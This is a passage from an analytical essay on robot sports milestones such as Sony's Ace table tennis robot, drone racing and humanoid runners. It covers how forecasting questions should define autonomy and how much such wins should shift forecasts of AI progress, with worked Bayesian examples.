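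People therefore have to start a stroke before they have seen much of the ball's flight. They predict the shot from the opponent's body and racket, which a good opponent uses to deceive them. Ace can wait to see where the ball goes. This gives Billingsley's objection weight beyond the cost of the cameras, because the equipment removes part of the problem that human players spend years learning to solve.

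Walia lists highly deceptive shots, along with Ace's limited reach and speed, among the things professionals could still use against it. Ace's body is also very unlike a human's. The Standard's *AI table tennis robot can beat elite players Sony says* describes a bulky machine as big as the table that constantly whirrs and rattles. The noise could slightly handicap opponents, who judge shots partly by the sound of the ball on the racket.

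Sony kept Ace's speed and reach close to a skilled athlete's. Mukai and colleagues argue that matches would stop being exciting if a robot's hardware far exceeded human ability, and they consider Ace's current hardware a good balance. This is a fair answer about racket speed, which Sony matched to the smashes of elite players, but it doesn't answer Billingsley's objection, because Sony made no similar attempt to limit the robot's sight or reaction time.

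A stronger reply is that the milestone concerns the task, not the imitation of a human body. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, which no person can do, yet few people dismiss its win. If the question is whether a machine can beat a champion at table tennis, a win with twelve cameras counts. Question writers who care about the body can specify it, as AI Impacts did when it asked about runners with "a bipedal robot body".

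This reply has a limit, because someone still has to define the task. Sony AI's president, Michael Spranger, imagined a machine that sucks in the ball and fires it back. It would return every shot without playing table tennis in any useful sense. The rules of the sport exclude such a machine by requiring players to strike the ball with a racket, but they don't limit how many eyes a player may have, since nobody writing them had a reason to.

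Ace should count as a robot that can beat professionals even though it uses outside cameras, but the cameras are a good reason to reject the stronger claim that it reads the game better than professionals do. Sony could test how much the difference in sensing matters by feeding Ace its measurements 200 milliseconds late and playing the same opponents again. DeepMind's later limits on AlphaStar are a precedent for such a test.

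### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases. "Expedition A3" refers to the humanoids that played table tennis against one another at the 2026 Games in Beijing.

| Case | Control during play | Sensing | Body | Human help | Rules and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Software | Operator entered the moves | None | Operator moved the pieces, team changed the program between games | Rules allowed the changes |
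| AlphaStar, January 2019 series | Software | Everything its units could see | None | New version for each game | No camera to move |
| DeepMind's arm, 2024 | Software | Cameras beside the table, motion capture of the opponent's racket | Arm on rails | None reported during play | Human served every point |
| Ace, 2026 | Software | Twelve cameras around the court | Arm on a sliding base | None reported during play | Serve from a cup, no changing ends |
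| Swift, 2022 | Software | Onboard | Drone matched to the pilots' | Researchers tuned it to the course beforehand | No special rules reported |
| MonoRace, 2025 | Software | Onboard | Same design as the pilots' | Team changed software between flights | Motion capture banned |
| Lightning, 2026 | Software | Route known in advance | Two legs | Battery changes and help after falls allowed | Separate lane, staggered starts |
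| Honor's remote-controlled runner, 2026 | Operator steered | Operator could watch the route | Two legs | Same as Lightning, plus the operator | Time multiplied by 1.2 |
| Expedition A3, 2026 | Software, according to an organiser | Ten cameras around the table | Two legs | None reported during play | Robots only |

Three possible clauses would sort these cases differently. A loose clause bans people from controlling the robot during play. A middle clause also bans them from changing its software or settings between the start and end of a match or race, but lets staff supply balls, change batteries and pick the robot up. A strict clause also requires the robot to carry all its sensors and computers, and bans anyone from touching it.

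| Case | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Yes | No | No |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 series | Yes | No | No |
| DeepMind's arm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ace | Yes | Yes | No |
| Swift | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MonoRace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lightning | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Honor's remote-controlled runner | No | No | No |
| Expedition A3 | Yes | Yes | No |

These answers cover only autonomy and equipment, not whether the machine beat a champion, and they assume the developers' and organisers' accounts are accurate. It is unclear whether Lightning qualifies under the strict clause because reports disagree on whether people picked up the winning robot or the remote-controlled one near the finish.

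Several answers also depend on what counts as one contest. Deep Blue fails the middle clause if the contest is the whole six-game match, but passes if each game is a separate contest. MonoRace passes because each flight was a separate race. If the clause covered the whole competition, the Delft team's software changes between flights could disqualify it.

The strict clause would exclude every table tennis robot in the table, including the one that beat Miu Hirano. Forecasters would in effect be predicting when someone will fit fast enough cameras to a moving robot. That is a reasonable thing to forecast, but few readers would infer it from the word "autonomous" in the question's title.

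### A model autonomy clause

The middle clause is the best starting point for a question about beating a champion. It needs to cover the whole session, since the model criterion for an Olympic champion counts every game in it. It should let the robot learn by itself and let staff restart a crashed computer, as long as they don't improve the software while doing so. It should also require logs, so that checking a suspicion like Kasparov's doesn't depend on the goodwill of the company under suspicion.

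A writer who wants parity of sensing as well can replace the sentence on equipment with "The robot must carry all its cameras and other sensors." For table tennis, the clause could read:

Play is autonomous if, from the first serve of the session to the last point, no person chooses or advises on the robot's movements, shots or tactics, or changes its software or settings. The robot may learn from the games by itself. With the umpire's permission, staff may supply balls, make repairs and restart unchanged software, but they may not serve or play any other part of a point. The robot may use cameras and computers outside its body. It may serve with one arm, and the players need not change ends. Both sides must follow the same scoring rules and time limits. The developer must give the panel a copy of the robot's software before play and the complete logs afterward.

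## What sports milestones show about the pace of AI progress

When a robot beats a professional at table tennis, forecasters usually want to draw a broader conclusion, such as that robots will soon be useful in ordinary homes or that AI as a whole is advancing faster than they thought. How much the win should change their forecasts depends on how likely it was if that conclusion is true, compared with if it is false.

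### A worked update

Take a forecaster who gives a 30% chance to "fast progress", which she defines as robots being able to do most household chores in unfamiliar homes by 2035. She thinks a robot had a 40% chance of beating a table tennis professional by the end of 2025 if progress is fast, and a 20% chance if it is slow. The numbers are only illustrative. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of a win if progress is fast / chance of a win if progress is slow)

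A 30% belief is the same as odds of 3 to 7. The win was twice as likely under fast progress, so the odds become 6 to 7, and her belief rises to 6/13, or about 46%.

The ratio of the two chances determines how far the win moves her belief in fast progress from its starting point of 30%. If she had put the chances at 4% and 2%, the win would have surprised her much more but moved her belief by the same amount. If she had put them at 95% and 90%, the win would have raised her belief only to 31%, however well the robot played.

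She also has to lower her estimate after a year without a win. If 2025 had ended without one, the ratio would have been 60% to 80%, and her estimate would have fallen from 30% to 24%. Someone who raises an estimate after every win but ignores the years without one will end up believing in fast progress whether or not it is happening.

Combining evidence from several wins is also risky. If the Beijing half-marathon result was also twice as likely under fast progress, a second update would raise a forecaster's probability of fast progress from 46% to 63%. That assumes the two results are independent, but both came during a boom in spending on robots. If the boom explains both, the second result adds less evidence than the first.

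### Milestones chosen after the event

The 46% figure applies only if the forecaster had table tennis in mind before the win. Suppose instead that she follows ten sports, each with a 40% chance of a robot win under fast progress and a 20% chance under slow progress, and that she hears about a sport only if a robot has won in it. The chance of at least one robot win is 99% under fast progress (1 − 0.6^10) and 89% under slow progress (1 − 0.8^10). Hearing that a robot has won in at least one sport should therefore raise her probability of fast progress from 30% to only 32%.

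She can recover much of the lost information by counting the sports in which robots have not won. If the ten results are independent, four wins out of ten would raise her belief to 55%, three would leave it at 31%, and two would lower it to 15%. This count is difficult because reporters write about the robot that beat a professional and rarely about the sports in which no robot has come close.

The 5-kilometre race avoids this problem because AI Impacts chose it in 2016, ten years before Lightning ran. Table tennis has been a challenge for robots since 1983, but the level a robot had to reach has changed with almost every project. Drone racing apparently had no dated forecast.

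Even with a list of milestones fixed in advance, one early success is weak evidence. In the 2016 survey, the typical respondent gave AI a 10% chance of outplaying professional game testers on all Atari games within five years, and a 50% chance within ten. DeepMind's program Agent57 later beat a human baseline on 57 Atari games. In *Atari early*, Grace (2020), who leads AI Impacts' surveys, judged that the survey task had probably become feasible in less than four years, but advised waiting for a few more results before drawing strong conclusions.

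The survey covered 32 tasks. If the respondents' forecasts were accurate, about three tasks should have become feasible by the dates to which they gave a 10% chance. One early arrival is roughly consistent with well-calibrated forecasts, but a reader who heard only about Atari could wrongly conclude that the forecasts were too cautious across the whole list.

### How long machines take to pass through the human range

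Another way to judge pace is to measure how long machines take to go from beating beginners to beating champions. One view is that the human range is narrow, so a machine that reaches the bottom will soon pass the top. *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* says this argument seemed very convincing at first, but that Grace's evidence pointed the other way.

That evidence comes from histories of individual tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) starts in 1957, when a program played at about beginner level, and ends in 2006, when the program Rybka's rating of 2902 passed Kasparov's 2851. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) covers a simpler board game, and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) covers a computer game. Two AI Impacts studies of image recognition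 found quicker progress: *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), about sorting photographs into categories, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, about spotting eye damage in medical images.

| Task | Start of the range | End of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
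| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the top-ranked player, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | New player, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below an expert | Expert | About 10 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

The dates are less precise than they look. The 1957 chess rating comes from a chart without a source. The StarCraft study starts with the original game and ends with its sequel, and relies on private conversations with programmers for the starting level. The draughts program Chinook never won a match against the world champion, Marion Tinsley. They drew six games before he withdrew because he had cancer. For Go, AI Impacts relies partly on a version of AlphaGo from October 2017, which won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten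 the top-ranked player that May.

The time a machine takes to cross the range also depends on the endpoint chosen. In chess, it was 40 years instead of 49 if the endpoint is Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997. Private tests can also suggest that a machine has crossed the range long before it has. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, Michael Caro's poker program ORAC reportedly beat professional-level players in private in 1983, then mostly lost to champions at the World Series of Poker the next year.

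Still, no plausible change to the dates would reduce the time for chess, draughts or Go from decades to a year or two. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) gives one reason chess took so long. Doubling a chess program's computing power adds only 30 to 60 Elo points, and about 2,050 points separated the beginner-level program of 1957 from Kasparov. Closing that gap with faster computers alone would take at least 34 doublings, or 68 years at one doubling every two years, so better software or more expensive machines must also have contributed.

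Machines can keep improving after they reach champion level. By 2020 the best chess program had a rating of 3558, more than 650 points above Rybka's in 2006. A win over a champion gets attention because the machine has passed the best humans, but its rate of improvement need not change at that point.

### How long table tennis took

For table tennis, the answer ranges from one year to 37, depending on the starting point.

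| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Andersson's robot "even beat" some people, 1988 | Ace beats a professional, December 2025 | About 37 years |
| Sony starts work on Ace, 2020 | Ace beats a professional, December 2025 | 5 to 6 years |
| DeepMind publishes amateur-level results, August 2024 | Ace beats a professional, December 2025 | 16 months |
| Ace is about even with elite players, April 2025 | Ace has beaten seven of eight new professionals, April 2026 | 1 year |

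The 37-year figure is the closest match to AI Impacts' method, although it is uncertain how well Andersson's robot played. The figure may also not cover the top of the range, since no robot has played the best men. By this measure, progress in table tennis has been at least as slow as in Go. But very few engineers worked on competitive table tennis for most of that period, so the 37 years reflect both the difficulty of the problem and a lack of interest in it.

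The most misleading figure is the 16 months between DeepMind's results and Sony's. Sony's robot, Ace, came from a different laboratory and was not an improved version of DeepMind's, so the gap does not measure how long robots took to go from amateur to professional level. DeepMind used a standard industrial arm. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team could not train a skill for very fast balls because of a lack of data and the limits of the hardware. Each of DeepMind's 17 networks had about 10,000 parameters, so together they were less than a twentieth of the size of Ace's 2026 policy.

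Ace had also been playing a table tennis coach since late 2023, about nine months before DeepMind published. Sony has not said how good Ace was then. By August 2024, it may already have been better than DeepMind's robot. If so, robots appeared to improve from amateur to professional level in 16 months only because the public learned about the weaker robot first.

The year from April 2025 to April 2026 is a more reliable measure of pace because it follows one project, but it covers only the top of the human range, which Ace had taken five years to reach. Sony AI describes the earlier stages as juggling a ball, then cooperative rallies, then matches against increasingly strong players. A forecaster who took the last year as the normal speed of progress would overlook the slower years before it.

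The interval was even shorter in running, where the best robot in Beijing went from slower than many amateurs to faster than the human record in a year. This comparison also involves two developers, since Honor did not build the 2025 winner. Running also differs from chess in that the human record is only about 2.8 times as fast as the winning robot of 2025, and vehicles passed the record speed long ago. Once engineers had solved balance and cooling well enough for a robot to run hard for an hour, more powerful motors could take it through much of the range of human running speeds in one step.

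### What carries over to other tasks

Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, compares the company's work on Ace, its table tennis robot, to the Apollo programme, which he values for the technologies that came out of it. Walia, a robotics lecturer, expects Ace's abilities to help robots in factories, homes and hospitals, where they have to respond to changing conditions.

The most general part of these systems is the way they learned. Ace, Swift and DeepMind's arm all trained in simulation and then worked on a real machine. The laboratories made different choices about much of the rest. For DeepMind's arm, D'Ambrosio and colleagues used an evolutionary method, which tries many small variations of a network and moves towards the ones that score best, because the common reinforcement learning algorithms they tried made the arm jerk. They also preferred many small networks, so that adding a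 new skill could not damage an old one. Sony used reinforcement learning for Ace, with a single network for rallies. Since both approaches produced a working robot, neither choice seems essential. Both projects did use a cycle of play and retraining.

Sony trained Ace with a method it had already used for GT Sophy, the program that reached superhuman level in the racing video game *Gran Turismo* in 2022. In both cases, the critic, the network that evaluates the policy during training, received information that the policy did not. For Ace, the critic receives the ball's exact state in simulation, while the policy gets only the imperfect measurements it would have on a real court. Training with this better-informed critic helps the policy learn to combine its sensor data and predict the ball's path. The robot doesn't need the critic during a match, so it can play without perfect information.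 Project leader Peter Dürr had not believed that the method would work on a physical robot.

Any robot with a good simulator could use this method, but a good simulator is hard to build. A table tennis ball is close to ideal for simulation because it is light, round and almost identical to every other ball. Even so, Sony's engineers discovered only recently that their model overestimated air resistance on very fast shots, so some smashes that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality. Simulation errors are likely to be much larger for a towel, which changes shape whenever a robot touches it, or a full kitchen drawer, which contains dozens of objects that push against one another.

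Other parts of Ace have few uses outside table tennis. Its serve search and its models of how the ball bounces off the racket are specific to the sport, and its spin system depends on a logo printed on the ball. Event cameras could help any robot that has to follow fast objects, but most household objects are usually stationary, and Ace has no hand to grasp them.

AI systems have adapted to new bodies better than to new tasks. One Chinese team moved its table tennis software from an arm on a rail to a humanoid in about ten days, and Dong and colleagues cite earlier research on a four-legged robot that plays with spin. These robots have very different shapes, but they all play table tennis. Sony did apply GT Sophy's methods to a very different task, but doing so took a new robot and years of work.

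Walia also suggests that Ace's reactions point towards robots that can safely share a workspace with people. That requires fast reactions, but it also requires abilities that Ace's matches don't test, because the robot and its opponent stay on opposite sides of a table. Early in the project, Ace's opponents also wore helmets, pads and glasses. A robot that helps someone lift a sofa has to touch the same object as the person and notice when they stumble.

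### How general-purpose robots do on unfamiliar tasks

If sports wins reflected broad progress, robots trained for many tasks should also be improving on jobs they haven't practised. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report from the research institute Epoch AI, assesses robots' reliability, speed, cost and ability to adapt to new conditions on industrial, household and navigation tasks. Rivière and Denain warn that a robot that seems to have solved a task in a demonstration may prove brittle in real use.

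Sports results cover these four qualities unevenly. Ace's matches measure speed very well, and they measure reliability against a small number of opponents. They don't measure cost. Opponents are the only new condition they test, because Sony plays every match on its own court with the same cameras.

NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard ranks general-purpose robot models on household tasks in simulation, using three sets of trials. The model in 17th place, Cosmos3-Edge-Policy, succeeded in 27% of trials in the first set (112 of 420), 17% in the second (141 of 840) and 15% in the third (33 of 220). The model in 20th place, π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 6%, 2% and 0.5%. Although these low-ranked results don't show how well the best model performs, they show that a model can have very general training and still fail at most of its tasks.

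A simulated test could understate or overstate how well a robot would do in a real kitchen. NVIDIA reports that models rank in much the same order on RoboLab as on a test with real robots. That supports using the leaderboard to compare models, but models can rank in the same order on two tests and still have different success rates on each.

Researchers are still developing ways to measure robots' abilities. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing tests for using short, simple or narrow tasks and for taking place only in simulation or only in the real world. It proposes a benchmark that combines the two. Simulation lets researchers run many trials cheaply but misses some problems that real machines have, while real trials are slow and expensive.

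Ace's record of 17 wins in 24 matches can't be compared with these success rates, because nobody has tried Ace on household tasks and it couldn't attempt most of them. Higher scores on unfamiliar tasks would be much more direct evidence of progress toward general-purpose robots than another win by a robot built for one sport.

### Moravec's observation

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do well at things adults find hard, such as board games, but struggled to see and move as well as a one-year-old. He argued that natural selection has refined perception and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so people use these abilities without apparent effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so people have to concentrate on it, and they easily mistake their own effort for the difficulty of the task.

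A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 28 years before the robot Ace first won a match against a table tennis professional. This order fits the idea that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, but it is weak evidence because professional table tennis is hard for people too. Running and laundry are a better comparison, because almost any adult can fold a shirt but hardly anyone can run a half-marathon in under an hour. The robot Lightning ran one in 50 minutes when folding laundry was still harder for robots, although the researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected machines to master laundry first.

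Within each sport, too, some skills are easier for robots than for people and others are harder. Ace reacts far faster than any person, but trouble reading spin, a skill Walia describes as largely intuitive for people, held back table tennis robots for decades. Racing drones can fly a prepared course faster than human champions, but a change in lighting that a human pilot would hardly notice can make them fail.

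Ace's wins are evidence against a cruder version of the claim, that physical skill itself is beyond machines. They suggest that variety is a bigger obstacle than speed or precision. A match has one ball, one table and a short list of legal shots, and Sony could record thousands of examples of what an opponent might do. A person tidying a kitchen handles objects of many shapes and materials, some of them new, which could be almost anywhere in the room.

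Moravec's observation is also easy to overuse, because people remember the cases that fit it and overlook the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. The observation is a good reason not to judge how hard a task is for robots by how hard people find it, but forecasters can't use it to predict which task robots will master next.

### Physical tasks in definitions of general AI

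A sports win matters even less for some of the best-known forecasts about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every "primarily non-physical occupation". The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050.

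A system could meet this definition without being able to pick up a table tennis racket. Sony announced Ace's results two days after the survey opened, but they gave the experts little reason to change their answers. The win could still be indirect evidence about when AGI will arrive, for example if it showed that a learning method works better than researchers had thought. But a forecaster who thinks the win is only 1.1 times as likely if AGI comes early as if it doesn't should raise a 30% probability of early AGI to 32%.

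Metaculus has two questions on general AI, and only one includes a physical task. The question on "weakly general" AI requires success at language, mathematics and a video game. The question on the first general AI system requires the system to be able to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, given suitable robot hardware and instructions that a person could read.

A table tennis win is slightly more relevant to that question, but building a model car requires different skills. The robot has to hold small parts, fit them together by touch and follow written steps over a long period. It can take its time, so Ace's main advantages would help little. Progress in assembling unfamiliar products in factories would be much better evidence.

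### Early signs, or money and effort

One reason to treat these milestones as early signs is that they came close together. Autonomous drones first beat champions without outside cameras in 2022, Ace first beat a professional in 2025, and a humanoid first ran a half-marathon faster than the human record in 2026. After decades of slow progress, several unconnected teams succeeded within four years, which suggests a shared cause, plausibly better training in simulation. The methods also don't always need huge resources, since Swift's policy learned to race in 50 minutes on a desktop computer.

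Ace's improvement during its last year supports this case too. Sony AI attributes it mostly to retraining with a larger network and harder shots, and AI has improved the same way in many other fields. A famous win has also been an early sign of further progress before. AlphaGo's success at Go led to AlphaZero, a more general DeepMind program that taught itself several board games. By late 2017, AlphaZero was playing chess at a rating of almost 3500, according to DeepMind, far above any human player's rating.

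Deep Blue is the main precedent for doubting that such victories help predict broader AI progress. It ran on chips designed for chess. Its win showed that a large company could beat Kasparov with enough specialised hardware, but gave little information about when computers would be able to do other things.

Ace resembles Deep Blue in several ways. Sony had its own semiconductor company to supply the sensors, built an arm for this one purpose and worked on the project for more than five years. Its account of the project names 29 team members besides Dürr. Stone says no earlier attempt had as good a robot or tracking system, and he credits the result to having the right team, hardware and innovations at the right moment. These resources make the achievement more impressive as engineering but less informative about AI progress. If a company willing to spend this much money and time would probably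 have succeeded even under slow progress, the likelihood ratio in the forecaster's update is close to one, and the result is only weak evidence of fast progress.

The argument from money and effort seems stronger for Ace. Its learning methods were necessary, but a DeepMind robot that used similar methods on a standard arm lost to every advanced amateur it played. Spending explains less of the drone results, because Swift and its opponents flew matched aircraft and its training was cheap. But Swift needed corrections specific to one course, so its wins are also weak evidence of how robots would perform in unfamiliar places.

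Replication would help show whether better methods or Sony's spending best explains Ace's results. If a university group with a small budget matched them within two years, using parts anyone could buy, that would suggest that the methods had become cheap and reliable and that Sony's spending had only brought the date forward. If only large companies with custom machines had robots at that level in 2030, money would be the better explanation. Researchers could track this by recording each year the cost of reaching a fixed standard, such as beating advanced amateurs like those DeepMind's robot played.

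Sony could run a more direct experiment. It could train the small 2025 networks for the 2026 arm and the large 2026 network for the old arm, then have both versions and the original 2025 and 2026 robots play the same opponents. If the large network won most of its matches even on the old arm, most of the improvement would be due to software. Sony's spending could still explain some of it, because the 2026 network also learned from matches that Sony had arranged against professionals.

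The most useful test for a general forecast would be to give Ace's team a different task, such as badminton or sorting unfamiliar parts on a fast conveyor belt, and record how long the engineering takes. Ace took more than five years, so if the second task took six months, much of the work on Ace would have been reusable.

In the worked example, the forecaster's belief in fast progress stood at 46% after the table tennis win. For such a test, suppose she gives a 30% chance of success at a second task within six months if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. A success would raise her belief to 72%, and a failure would lower it to 40%.
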